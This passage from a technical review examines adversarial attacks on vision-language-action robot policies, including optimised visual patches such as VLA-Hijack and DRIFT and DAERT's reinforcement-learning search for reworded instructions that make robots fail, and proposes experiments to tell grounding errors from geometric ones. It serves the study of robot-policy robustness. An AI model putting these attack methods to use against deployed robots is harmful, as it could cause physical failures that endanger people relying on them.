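Research on ordinary vision-language models gives another reason not to equate disrupted features with failed grounding. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined VT-Attack, which slightly alters a whole image to disrupt a vision encoder. They used each image's caption to map the regions the text refers to, and compared this map with where VT-Attack changed the features most.

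The two maps had a rank correlation of only 0.05. When the researchers took the top 20% of squares from each map, the overlap divided by the combined area was 0.13. Two random selections of that size would give about 0.11, so the attack hit the relevant regions barely more often than chance. Those regions do matter, because hiding them removed more of a caption's keywords than hiding the same number of random squares.

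An attack can therefore cause large changes in an encoder without concentrating on the parts of the image that the text is about. When Zhang and colleagues directed the perturbation at those parts, it transferred better to models with different architectures, so grounding may be a good target for transferable attacks even though existing attacks mostly miss it. But their study used faint perturbations of whole images to change written answers, and the result may not carry over to a patch on a robot's table.

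### What attention maps leave open

Most of the direct evidence for grounding failures comes from attention maps, which show how much weight a network gives each image square. Xu and colleagues plotted the attention of three instruction tokens in OpenVLA. The tokens attended to the arm and the main objects when there was no patch or a noise patch in the corner, but mostly to the patch when an EDPA patch was in the same corner. Fu and colleagues show similar maps, where UADA splits attention between the arm and the patch, while VLA-Hijack moves nearly all of it to the patch.

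These maps show that the optimised pattern attracts attention and noise doesn't. They don't show how the model interprets the patch, because attention would move in much the same way if the model represented the patch as the robot's arm, as the bowl, or only as something highly salient. They also don't show that the shift in attention causes the wrong movement, since scrambled features might cause both. In Lu and colleagues' ablation, dropping the loss that draws attention to the patch changed the victim models' success rate by only one percentage point.

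VLA-Hijack takes its weights from an encoder's attention map, which can be nearly useless for finding the image regions that the full model relies on. Zhang and colleagues compared the image squares that LLaVA, a vision-language model, attends to while answering with those highlighted by CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder LLaVA uses. For the top 20% of squares, the overlap ratio was 0.112, almost exactly what chance would give.

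### Tests that could show a grounding failure

Stronger tests change one thing at a time and measure the policy's movements. They work best on single frames or the first moments of a rollout, before errors accumulate. Each should also include a noise patch.

#### Moving the patch

If a policy mistakes the patch for something, moving the patch should change the error in a predictable way. Let h be the position of the hand, g the position of the target and q the position of the patch, all measured on the table. The correct movement is g − h. The possible mistakes give different errors:

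| What the policy mistakes the patch for | Movement | Error | If the patch moves 10 cm left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own hand | g − q | h − q | The error shifts 10 cm right |
| The target | q − h | q − g | The error shifts 10 cm left |
| Nothing in particular | Varies | Unrelated to q | No consistent shift |

Fu and colleagues say the policy plans its movement from the patch instead of the arm, which predicts the first row. Their reported failure rates can't confirm this, since all three rows can end in failure.

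Real policies will follow the formulas only roughly. They output small steps, so the direction of the error is more informative than its length. A policy influenced by both the real arm and the patch might plan from a point between them, which would shrink the shift but keep its direction. The patch should not overlap the arm or the objects in any position. If a patch always pushes the arm to the left, wherever it is placed, it controls the movement, but the policy isn't mistaking it for anything in the scene.

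#### Swapping the named object

Researchers can test the link between words and objects by changing only the instruction. With a bowl and a mug on the table, they ask for the bowl in one run and the mug in the next. If the patched robot misses both but heads in two different directions, the instruction still affects its movement. If it heads for the same place each time, the patch may have broken the link.

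Many policies fail this test without any attack. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, robots given an unfamiliar instruction in a familiar scene often reached for the object from the training task instead of the one the instruction named. The test should therefore count only pairs of runs in which the robot switches objects with a noise patch in view.

Asking for "the left plate" and then "the right plate" may be a more sensitive test than swapping nouns. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered LIBERO instructions for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both policies reacted relatively little when the instruction named an object that was not in the scene, but strongly when a direction was reversed. These measurements show that direction words influence the movement, but not that the policies interpret them correctly, so the clean runs still have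 to confirm that the robot goes to the requested plate.

#### Consulting a detector or the joint sensors

An object detector trained independently of the policy can check whether the bowl is still clearly visible in the patched frame. If the detector finds the bowl but the robot goes elsewhere, occlusion is an unlikely explanation. Pang and colleagues propose a similar comparison as a defence but haven't tested it.

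The detector also needs to be checked, because patches can fool detectors too. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) made patches that hide a person from six detectors and five small vision-language models, with one patch for each model. They counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a grey patch of the same size. The detectors failed on 18% to 78% of those images and the vision-language models on 9% to 58%. A patch made for a robot policy is much less likely to fool a detector, but testing the detector on a few frames with known object positions would confirm this.

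Liang and colleagues also sort the failures by whether the model returned no box, a box on the patch, or a box somewhere else. PaliGemma 2 nearly always returned no box, while Qwen3-VL nearly always put the box somewhere else. The researchers attribute the difference largely to the models' output formats. A robot policy has to output a movement even if it can't locate the bowl at all, so an arm that goes to the wrong place doesn't prove that the policy located the bowl there.

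For the arm, the robot's joint sensors are a better reference than any detector, because a sticker can't affect them. Wang, Li and Xu use the joint angles and the camera's calibration to calculate which squares should show the robot. They then measure how robot-like the features of every square are. If π_k is the share of the total robot-likeness in square k, and d_k is the distance from that square to the nearest one that should show the robot, the mismatch is

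$$
D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}
$$

If 70% of the robot-likeness is on the real arm and 30% is on a patch ten squares away, D is √(0.3 × 10²), or about 5.5 squares. They use a high D as an alarm, but it can also serve as a diagnosis if the robot-likeness is concentrated on the patch rather than scattered over the frame. D describes only the encoder's features, not whether the rest of the policy acts on them.

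#### Restoring clean features

Activation patching, which has nothing to do with adversarial patches, can test whether a change in particular features causes the wrong movement. The researcher runs the policy on a clean frame and saves its internal features. During a second run, on the same frame with the adversarial patch, they replace the features of chosen squares with the saved ones. If a_clean, a_adv and a_rest are the movements in the clean, attacked and restored runs, the share of the error that the restoration removes is

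$$
R = 1 - \frac{\|a_{\text{rest}} - a_{\text{clean}}\|}{\|a_{\text{adv}} - a_{\text{clean}}\|}
$$

If the attack works by hiding the arm, restoring the squares that show the arm should give a high R, and restoring the same number of background squares should not. If it works by hiding the bowl, restoring the bowl's squares should give the highest R. If every set of squares gives about the same R, the patch has disrupted the scene in general, and calling the result a "grounding failure" adds no information.

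*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that putting clean features into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted features into a clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. For VLA-Hijack, it would also be useful to insert only the damaged arm features into an otherwise clean frame. If the robot still moved correctly, the damage to those features couldn't explain the attack by itself.

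A low R for a few squares is weak evidence, because the information may also exist elsewhere. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that replacing features at a single position, the usual method for language models, doesn't work for vision-language models, because visual information is spread over many image tokens. Replacing the features at all positions changed 60% to 84% of the answers. The researcher should therefore start with large groups of squares and then shrink the groups. A faster method estimates the effects from gradients, but Wulff and Cangelosi found its estimates reliable for GR00T N1.7 and not for π0.5, so π0.5 needs the full procedure.

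These tests can also reveal a weakness that two policies share even when no single patch transfers between them. A researcher could make one patch against OpenVLA and another against π0.5, then restore the arm's features in each policy. If that corrected most of the error in both, and restoring other squares did not, both policies would depend on seeing their arm.

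## Telling geometric errors from other failures

A success rate counts all failures the same way. If a robot told to pick up a bowl ends a rollout with the bowl still on the table, it may have reached for the wrong bowl, closed its gripper five centimetres to the side of the right one, or never reached for anything. Only the second case is a geometric error, in which the robot identifies the right object but misjudges its position, distance, direction or orientation. The arm usually takes a different path in each case, so researchers can tell the cases apart by examining individual rollouts.

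### How to read a rollout

A simulator can log the position of the robot's hand, the position of every object and the gripper command at each time step. The researcher compares each attacked rollout with a clean one and one with a noise patch, all from the same starting arrangement, and works through five questions:

1. Which object did the hand come closest to before the gripper first closed?
2. How close did it come to the right object? (The clean rollout supplies the normal value, which isn't zero because the log measures to the centre of the object.)
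3. In which direction did it miss?
4. Was the hand at the wrong angle when it got there?
5. When did the gripper close, and how far was it from the object at that moment?

For the third question, let m be the hand's position relative to the object at the closest approach, minus the same quantity in the clean rollout. Let u be a vector of length 1 pointing from the main camera to the object. The miss then has two parts:

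$$
m_{\text{along}} = m\cdot u, \qquad m_{\text{across}} = \sqrt{\|m\|^2 - (m\cdot u)^2}
$$

A 5 cm miss with 4.8 cm along the line of sight has only 1.4 cm across it. If most misses look like this, the policy is probably misjudging depth. Misses across the line of sight suggest that it places the object in the wrong part of the image. For the fourth question, if R_clean and R_adv are the hand's rotation matrices at the closest approach, the angle between the two orientations is

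$$
\varphi = \arccos\frac{\operatorname{tr}(R_{\text{clean}}^{\top} R_{\text{adv}}) - 1}{2}
$$

| Object approached | Closest approach | Gripper closes | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another one | Close to that object | On that object | Grounding error |
| The right one | A few centimetres off | Beside it | Geometric error in position |
| The right one | Close | On it, at a wrong angle | Geometric error in orientation |
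| The right one | Close | Too early, or never | Broken grasp sequence |
| None | Far | Long before arrival | Unclear without a further test |
| None | Far | Never | General disruption |

The robot's first departure from the clean path is the most informative, because once it has knocked the bowl over, its later movements mostly reflect the unfamiliar scene.

#### Failures at one of two objects

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how the robot handled each object in failed rollouts. The team made universal patches using FastWAM, a "world action model" that combines control with predictions of how the scene will change, and placed them under an object named in the instruction. In six of LIBERO's Long tasks, the robot has to move two objects. When the patch was under the second object, nearly every rollout failed for all five policies tested. But in 87% of the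 failures for one patch and 90% for another, the robot had already handled the first object correctly.

The patches therefore didn't disable the policies altogether. The policies mostly failed at the object on top of the patch. Liu and colleagues don't report how far the gripper was from that object, so the failures could be errors of grounding, geometry or grasping. Some long tasks fail late anyway, so the same count with the patch under the first object would also help.

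This study also provides the strongest evidence so far that one patch can disrupt policies with very different designs. π0 succeeded 76.25% of the time with a random patch under the object and 24.25% of the time with a patch made on FastWAM. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rates were 87.5% and 49.25%. Placement mattered a great deal. Moving the same patch to three fixed spots on the table raised π0's success rate to between 50% and 77%. Other patches may have transferred poorly partly because they were in less damaging places or were smaller than this one, which is 25 cm wide. The policies also aren't fully independent. All five complete at least 93% of LIBERO's tasks without a patch, which suggests that they learned from the same demonstrations.

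### A gripper that closes too early

Tae and Lee recorded the arm's path on five Spatial tasks, with and without DRIFT, their adversarial patch, which targets the first denoising step. The two rollouts in each pair started from the same state.

| | Clean | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper first closes | Around step 46 | Step 3.8 on average, step 7 at the latest |
| Closest approach to the object | Reaches it | 18.6 cm on average |
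| Movement of the arm | Short and direct | 40.6 cm on average, more than in the clean rollouts |

They call this failure a "phantom grasp", because the robot moves through the scene with its gripper already closed on nothing.

The early closing doesn't look like a geometric error. A policy that only misjudged the bowl's position would normally move to the wrong place and close its gripper there. π0 also carries out five movements before it plans again, so the command to close came from its first or second plan, before many mistakes could accumulate.

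Tae and Lee describe the failure as spatial too, because the arm never came near the object. But the gripper's early closing could have caused the 18.6 cm distance. In the demonstrations, a closed gripper usually means the robot is carrying something. A policy that has closed its gripper on air may skip the search for the bowl and move to the next stage. The arm should then head for the plate, but the published measurements don't include its distance from the plate.

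The size of π0's movement errors also fits a faulty gripper command. On Spatial, DRIFT changed π0's output by 10.5% of the largest change possible, averaged over the seven components of a movement. Switching the gripper from open to closed can contribute up to 100%/7, or 14.3%, so it could account for the whole change. On π0.5, the change was 23.5%, more than the gripper alone can contribute, so the patch must have altered the arm's movements as well. The two policies may therefore fail in different ways. Reporting the change for each component separately would show whether they do.

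Some evidence suggests a grounding error. In one task, 28% to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the wrist image went to the patch, compared with 1.7% for the same region when the patch was absent. But attention maps don't establish causes, and this measurement covers only three early steps of one rollout.

Two interventions on the gripper would help to decide between the explanations. The first is to hold the gripper open in a patched rollout until the arm reaches an object or the usual closing time has passed:

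- If the arm reaches the bowl correctly, only the grasp sequence is broken.
- If it goes to another object, the policy has a grounding error.
- If it stops a few centimetres from the bowl, the error is geometric.
- If it wanders, the patch has disrupted the policy more generally.

The second intervention forces the gripper shut at step 4 of a clean rollout. If the arm then also stays about 18 cm from the bowl, early closing is enough to explain the distance. Until someone runs these tests, a broken grasp sequence is the best description of DRIFT's effect on π0, though the evidence comes from only five rollouts.

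### Do vision-language models have weak geometry?

Many policies could share a geometric weakness if they inherited it from the vision-language models they were built on. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer et al., 2026) tested six such models with pairs of images. The second image was a transformed version of either the first image or a different one, and the model had to tell which. The transformations were rotation, resizing and no change. The rotation test used photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches and handwritten characters from 50 scripts.

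The table gives accuracy on the rotation test, where guessing scores 50%. The last column shows how often the same models correctly named the object in the sketches.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches | Characters | Naming the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.5% | 92.3% | 75.6% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7% | 86.5% | 76.9% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 77.7% | 57.3% | 54.2% | 96.5% |
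| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.6% | 52.8% | 56.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.4% | 52.3% | 50.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.3% | 50.4% | 51.0% | 96.5% |

The smaller Qwen models are the most relevant to robots, because developers build policies on models of about that size. They could name nearly every object but barely beat guessing on rotated sketches. Size changes were easier, with accuracy of at least 95% on English letters and between 74% and 83% on the 50 scripts. All the models except Qwen2.5-VL-7B were nearly perfect at matching identical characters.

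Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models lack robust geometric reasoning and rely on recognising familiar things. However, part of the problem is a tendency to answer "no". On the handwritten characters, the Qwen models accepted at most 14% of genuine rotations and rejected at least 94% of false pairs. Showing GPT-5.2 two labelled examples raised its acceptance of rotated Malayalam characters from 34% to 85%, and it accepted hardly any more false pairs. This suggests that GPT-5.2 could already do much of the comparison. Qwen2.5-VL-32B improved less, because it also began to accept many false pairs.

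The study also measured how much the output of several vision encoders changes when an image rotates. SigLIP's features stayed fairly similar, while DINOv2's changed the most. Stable features help a model recognise a rotated mug, but a robot also has to know which way the handle points, and features that didn't change at all with rotation wouldn't contain that information. By this measure, DINOv2 may be the more useful half of OpenVLA's encoder, although the study compared one summary of each image, while OpenVLA uses the features of every image patch.

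#### Missing rules and fragile ones

*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for a wrong answer. A rule is absent if the model can't work out the relationship in the picture, and fragile if the model gives the right answer but abandons it when someone disagrees. Its benchmark, GRIP, contains 100,000 images in 34 areas, from cube nets to gear trains. Code draws each image and calculates the answers, so no one has to label the images by hand.

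Each image comes with five questions of different kinds. For a stack of blocks, the first is how many blocks there are, the fourth is whether the stack will tip over, and the fifth is what would happen without the top block. Accuracy dropped sharply by the fourth question for all 16 models. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 82.8% on the first question to 52.4% on the fourth, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct fell from 56.4% to 30.7%. In the tests of the ten hosted models, always giving the most common answer would score 27.5% on the fourth question, so the weaker models had little useful ability on it.

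Jawaid and colleagues tested fragility by replying to each of the ten hosted models with a false claim. Depending on the model, this led it to abandon 6.18 to 72.8 percentage points more of its correct answers than it changed without a challenge. By contrast, adding visual noise lowered accuracy by at most 6.1 points.

This kind of fragility concerns how models respond to disagreement, not to patches, but the distinction between a missing ability and a disrupted one is also useful for robots. A policy that misses objects in new positions without any patch lacks the ability to locate them. If it finds them with a noise patch in view but not with an optimised one, it has the ability but the attack disrupts it. Attack studies can measure only the second case, so they have to place objects where the policy normally succeeds.

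#### The link to robot control

Neither study tested a robot. Qiu and colleagues used only flat transformations, and Jawaid and colleagues warn against treating GRIP scores as a direct estimate of performance in the physical world. Fine-tuning on robot data might also teach a model the geometry it lacked.

Changing the scene that a policy sees gives more direct evidence. π0.5 succeeded in 48.5% of simulated rollouts after the main camera moved, but in about 96% after a change in lighting or texture. UniVLA completed at most 4% of LIBERO tasks when the objects were in new positions. These results suggest that policies depend heavily on familiar layouts, perhaps because they represent geometry poorly or because they memorised the movements for each task. To find out whether a weakness comes from the ancestor, researchers could fine-tune several vision-language models on the same robot data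 and check whether those with better geometry scores make fewer geometric errors.

### Teaching a policy geometry

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *GLaD*, tried to add geometry during pretraining. Their teacher was VGGT, a network that estimates depth, 3D points and camera positions from ordinary images. They took UniVLA and continued its training with a combined loss

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\,\|g(H) - F_{\text{VGGT}}\|^2
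$$

where H holds the language model's final internal states for the image squares, F_VGGT holds the teacher's features, and g is a small network that converts one format into the other. The second term rewards the policy for representing the scene in a way that allows g to recover the teacher's geometry.

Average success on LIBERO rose from 92.5% to 94.1%. A harder test, LIBERO-PRO, changes either the appearance of the objects or their positions.

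| Suite | Changed appearance: UniVLA | GLaD | Changed positions: UniVLA | GLaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98% | 98% | 0% | 12% |
| Object | 82% | 86% | 4% | 3% |
| Goal | 62% | 81% | 4% | 4% |
| Long | 47% | 54% | 1% | 2% |

Guo and colleagues take the gains under changed appearance as evidence that the policy learned geometry, but changed positions test this more directly, and GLaD still failed at least 88% of the time when positions changed. Its 12% success rate on Spatial could come largely from one task, since a suite has only ten. The teacher seems to have made the policy less dependent on colours and textures without teaching it to find objects in new places. Even the gains under changed appearance may not be due to the teacher, because the comparison lacks a version of UniVLA that received the same extra training without it.

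Another version used PI3, a different geometry network, in place of VGGT. Success on Spatial fell from 95.0% to 65.2%, while success on Object rose slightly. So the choice of geometric features affects control, but adding geometry doesn't always help.

### Correcting for a moved camera

Surprisingly small changes can restore a policy after its camera moves. The figure of 48.5% for π0.5 comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*. They recorded one demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint and used it to fit a correction, leaving the rest of the policy unchanged. If F is the encoder's output for an image square, the smaller of their two corrections replaces it with

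$$
\hat{F} = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta
$$

where ⊙ multiplies the numbers one by one. γ and β contain 2,048 numbers each and are the same for every square. This raised the success rate to 87.1%. A larger correction, which adjusts the encoder with 4.7 million parameters, reached 90.8%. Fine-tuning 467 million parameters across the policy did no better, at 90.3%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the encoder's spatial representation was misaligned and that the rest of the policy still worked. But the smaller correction can't have repaired the geometry. Moving the camera shifts the bowl to different squares of the image, and a correction that adjusts every square alike can't shift it back. Perhaps the later layers could already handle the new positions once the features had a familiar scale. π0.5 also has a wrist camera, which wasn't moved, so the correction may have worked by reducing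 the main camera's influence. Covering each camera in turn would test this.

The supplement to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* gives a proof that small corrections are enough, but the proof assumes that such a correction can bring the new features close to the old camera's average feature. Setting γ to −1 and β to that average would satisfy this assumption exactly. The policy would then receive the same features for every image and so get no visual information.

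*AnyCamVLA* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and corrects the viewpoint by reconstructing what the training camera would have seen. This adds about 30 milliseconds per frame and can fail when the only camera is far from the original position or when large areas are hidden. The method gives the policy familiar images but doesn't improve its grasp of geometry.

The published tests of GLaD and the two small corrections don't include optimised patches. Success after a camera move is weak evidence of protection against such patches. A new viewpoint changes the features in a fixed way that a demonstration can reveal in advance, but an attacker can optimise a new patch against the corrected policy.

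### A test for a shared geometric weakness

If patches exploit weak geometry, policies with reliable 3D information should make fewer geometric errors under attack. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest existing comparison. It runs the same attack methods on OpenVLA and on SpatialVLA, which adds 3D positions to its visual input. Under UADA, the failure rate was 100% on OpenVLA and 39.45% on SpatialVLA. Under TMA, it was 100% and 54.65%. But SpatialVLA also uses different action tokens, which matters for attacks that compute their loss on those tokens. The failure rates also include tasks that the policies would have failed without an attack, and the comparison doesn't include a noise patch.

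*On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models with 3D point-cloud input are also vulnerable to attack, although making them give a chosen answer was harder than with image models. For robots, a flat sticker is an unfair way to compare policies with and without depth input, because it changes the colour image but hardly affects a depth camera. A policy with depth input could resist the sticker because one of its inputs is intact. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) used optimised 3D objects instead of flat patches, and they disrupted robot policies more effectively as the camera moved. Such an object also appears in the depth image, so it is a fairer test of a policy with depth input.

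A fair experiment would train three versions of one policy, with the same ancestor, robot data and action head. The first receives colour images only, the second also receives the correct depth image, and the third receives a depth image from an unrelated scene. The third version controls for the extra input and parameters. Researchers would then:

1. Move the objects without any patch, to check that correct depth really improves the policy's geometry.
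2. Make a new flat patch and a new 3D object against each version, with the same size, placement, loss and number of optimisation steps.
3. Run each attack alongside an unoptimised patch or object of the same shape.
4. Classify the failures by the rollout procedure and compare the rate of geometric errors, not only the success rate.

| Effect of correct depth under attack | Likely reading |
|---|---|
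| Fewer geometric errors with both attacks, other failures unchanged | The attacks exploit weak geometry |
| Fewer errors with the flat patch only | The depth image was merely out of the patch's reach |
| Fewer failures of every kind | Depth makes the policy more robust in general |
| The same improvement with unrelated depth | The extra input or parameters are responsible |
| No improvement | The attacks probably exploit something else |

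Detecting a fall in geometric errors from 30% to 15% of rollouts takes about 120 independent rollouts per condition. Each version also needs several training seeds and several patches. To show that the weakness is shared, the researchers would need to find the same pattern in policies from at least one other ancestor, preferably one with a different vision encoder. They could then swap the patches between the colour-only policies to see whether one patch exploits the weakness in both.

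## Reworded instructions found with a proxy policy

Robots can also fail because of how someone words a request. A policy that reliably puts the black bowl on the plate may fail when a longer sentence asks for much the same thing. An attacker can search for such rewordings with one policy and try them on others. These rewordings seem to transfer much better than patches do. The policies may share a fault in how they connect words to the scene, or they may all fail on the same unfamiliar wording because they were trained on the same few sentences.

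### How DAERT trains its rewriter

The best-known attack of this kind is DAERT (Diversity-Aware Embodied Red Teaming), from Tong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*. It uses reinforcement learning to train a generator that rewords robot instructions. The generator proposes a rewording, a policy attempts the task in a simulator, and the generator earns a reward if the robot fails. In experiments on π0 and OpenVLA, the average success rate fell from 93.33% to 5.85%.

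Failure First's unofficial summary of the same title identifies π0 as the proxy and describes the training in more detail. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to find one trick that makes the proxy fail, such as a particular prefix, and then repeats it. DAERT instead scores each possible next word by the average result over all continuations. If s is the sentence so far, w the next word, s′ the extended sentence, V the vocabulary and r the reward, a score of this type has the form

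$$
Q(s,w) = r(s,w) + \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w'\in V} Q(s',w')
$$

Suppose one opening has ten possible endings, of which one makes π0 fail every time and the rest never do. A second opening also has ten endings, of which six make π0 fail 80% of the time and the rest never do. A generator that looks for the best single ending picks the first opening, because 1.0 is higher than 0.8. But the second opening has a higher average failure rate, 0.48 compared with 0.1, and yields six attacks instead of one. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also searches for varied instructions.

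Using diverse rewordings makes it less likely that the whole attack depends on one quirk of the proxy, but different sentences can still work for the same reason. Promptfoo's *Diverse VLA Linguistic Fragility*, a database entry about DAERT, lists three of DAERT's rewordings. They have 29 to 34 words, compared with 6 to 11 in the originals, and all three include requests for extra care or precision. If π0 simply fails on long instructions, all three work because of their length.

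### Does the new instruction ask for the same task?

According to Failure First, DAERT rejects rewordings of more than 50 words and requires each one to score at least 0.6 out of 1 for similarity to the original, as judged by a language model. This threshold is loose because 0.6 corresponds to a 3 on the 0-to-5 scale that people used to rate the model's training sentence pairs, and a 3 means "roughly equivalent" with some important information different or missing.

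One of the examples from Promptfoo starts from "Put the black bowl on the plate". The table takes the 34-word replacement apart.

| Change | Effect on the task |
|---|---|
| "Retrieve" and "lower it into place" for "put" | None |
| "matte-finished" | None, if the bowl really is matte |
| "adjacent to the striped plate" | None, if that describes the intended bowl; otherwise it may point to another bowl or to nothing |
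| "precisely align its center" | Adds a requirement |
| "gently" | Adds a requirement |
| "without disturbing any other objects" | Adds a requirement |

The two instructions are therefore not equivalent. A robot that pushes a cup aside and leaves the bowl near the edge of the plate has followed the short instruction but not the long one.

The added requirements don't make the test unfair, because LIBERO only checks whether the bowl ends up on the plate. A robot that follows the long instruction also completes the short one, unless moving carefully takes too long. False descriptions are a bigger problem. If the plate has no stripes, the instruction refers to something that isn't there, and hesitating is a reasonable response. Checking that following the new instruction always completes the original task, and that every description fits the scene, would be better than using a similarity score.

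Removing the changes one at a time would show which of them π0 can't handle. If success returns when "matte-finished" goes, geometry had nothing to do with the failure. But if it returns only when the alignment clause goes, the cause is still unclear, because that clause adds both a geometric requirement and unfamiliar words. Four instructions would separate the two:

| | Familiar words | Unfamiliar words |
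|---|---|---|
| Original task | Put the black bowl on the plate | Deposit the black vessel upon the dish |
| Exact position required | Put the black bowl on the middle of the plate | Align the black vessel's centre with the dish's |

"Middle" counts as familiar because LIBERO has a task about a middle drawer. A drop from left to right would suggest that the wording caused the failures, and a drop from top to bottom would suggest that the extra requirement did. The top-to-bottom drop would be evidence of a geometric error only if the logged rollouts showed the hand reaching the right objects and missing by a few centimetres. Neither Failure First nor Promptfoo describes a test like this.

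### What the transfer results support

Failure First reports that DAERT's rewordings lowered the success rate of a LIBERO-trained OpenVLA from 76.50% to 6.25%. This is a relative drop of 92%, compared with 94% for π0. If the OpenVLA test used sentences found with π0, as the summary implies, the attack transferred almost completely. By comparison, the strongest patch that Lu and colleagues made on OpenVLA from simulated frames lowered π0's success rate by only six percentage points.

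According to the summary, rewordings found with π0 also worked on OpenVLA in a second simulator, SimplerEnv, and on 3D-Diffuser Actor, a policy that receives 3D points instead of flat images, in a third, CALVIN. The summary gives no success rates for either test. CALVIN's tasks differ from LIBERO's, so at most the style of rewording is universal, not a particular sentence such as one about LIBERO's black bowl.

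Failure First concludes that this transfer "proves" that DAERT isn't just overfitting to one model's artifacts and that it exposes a fundamental failure in how policies ground geometric reasoning. The first conclusion is reasonable if the unreported rates are high, but the second doesn't follow. Promptfoo also describes failures of visual grounding and geometric reasoning, but attributes them to the policies' reliance on surface patterns in the wording, which would be enough to cause the failures without any fault in geometry. The abstract by Tong and colleagues makes no claim about geometry, only about vulnerability to linguistic variation.

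Transfer between policies can't settle whether they share a faulty understanding of geometry. LIBERO's four suites contain 40 tasks, each with one instruction. Two controllers that looked up the instruction in a list of those 40 sentences and ran the matching program would both fail on every new sentence. Rewordings would therefore transfer perfectly between them, even though neither has any understanding of geometry. Real policies are better than this, but the same logic applies to the extent that they memorise instructions.

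Failure First supports the geometric explanation by saying that tasks in the Spatial suite are much more susceptible than those in Object. However, the success rates listed for Tong and colleagues are 7.4% on Spatial and 8.8% on Object, a difference of only 1.4 percentage points. The lowest rate, 3%, was on Goal, the suite that depends most on the instruction.

### Two controls for a rewording

An unoptimised paraphrase is the text equivalent of a noise patch. LIBERO-Para provides such paraphrases for the Goal suite. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), it has 4,092 test cases, of which 870 change the words for the action, 259 change the words for the object, and 2,963 change both. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that policies with success rates of 97% to 99% on the normal Goal instructions fall to between 46%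 and 76% on these paraphrases. If π0 falls into the same range, unoptimised paraphrasing accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of DAERT's damage on Goal, and the search adds the rest. A closer control would also match the length of DAERT's sentences.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that the policies most robust to changed wording were not the ones most robust to changes in the scene, so a test with patches can't replace one with paraphrases.

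The other control is an instruction that the policy can't use. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Zhan, Chen and colleagues replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something". Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated the instructions into nine languages. The table compares the success rates with DAERT's. (DAERT's rate on Long follows from its average of 5.85%.)

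| Instruction | Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAERT's rewordings | π0 | 7.4% | 8.8% | 3% | 4.2% |
| "Do something" | π0 with Zhan and colleagues' correction | 79.0% | 96.2% | 5.4% | 69.4% |
| Nine other languages | OpenVLA-OFT | 49–64% | 73–98% | 6–15% | 65–84% |
| Nine other languages | π0.5 | 68–75% | 68–81% | 11–17% | 71–78% |

On Goal, the policies succeed about 10% of the time with the translated instructions, which is what a robot would achieve by ignoring the instruction and always performing the same one of the ten tasks. The policies do much better in the other suites, where they can often rely on the scene instead of the instruction.

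This makes DAERT's result on Object surprising. If π0 merely failed to understand the rewordings, it should still complete many of the tasks, as it does when told to "do something". The long English sentences seem to actively disturb its movements. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhan and colleagues had modified π0 to make it less sensitive to wording. A direct test would be to shuffle the words of each DAERT sentence. If the unmodified π0 failed just as often on the shuffled sentences, the failures would have little to do with what the sentences mean.

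Failure First says that DAERT's experiments excluded π0.5 because it succeeded even when told to take no action. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also found that several policies were largely insensitive to changes in language because they tended to ignore it. Excluding such policies makes sense when studying how language causes failures, but it also removes the victim models most likely to resist the attack. And π0.5 doesn't always ignore language, since translating the instructions cut its success on Goal from 97.6% to between 11% and 17%.

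### Evidence that policies depend on training phrases

*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, by Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, found little variety in the instructions in several widely used robot datasets. Policies derived from different models can therefore have very similar gaps in the language they can handle.

Watts and Cui (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Rephrase Before You Act*. They changed one word or phrase in the instruction at a time, testing π0.5 on LIBERO and a version of π0 on simulated tasks based on BridgeData V2.

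| Change | Policy | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| "Switch on the stove" to "switch on the hot plate" | π0.5 | 100% to 2% |
| "Fire up the stove" to "turn on the stove" | π0.5 | 100% to 6% |
| "Plate" to "dish" | π0.5 | Down 56 points |
| "Plate" to "dish" | π0 | Down 19 points |
| "Purple eggplant" to "eggplant", one task | π0 | 69% to 8% |

Some of these effects have more than one explanation. Many LIBERO scenes contain a dinner plate, so "hot plate" may send the arm to the wrong object. But both policies do worse when "dish" replaces "plate", as expected if both learned mainly from the word "plate".

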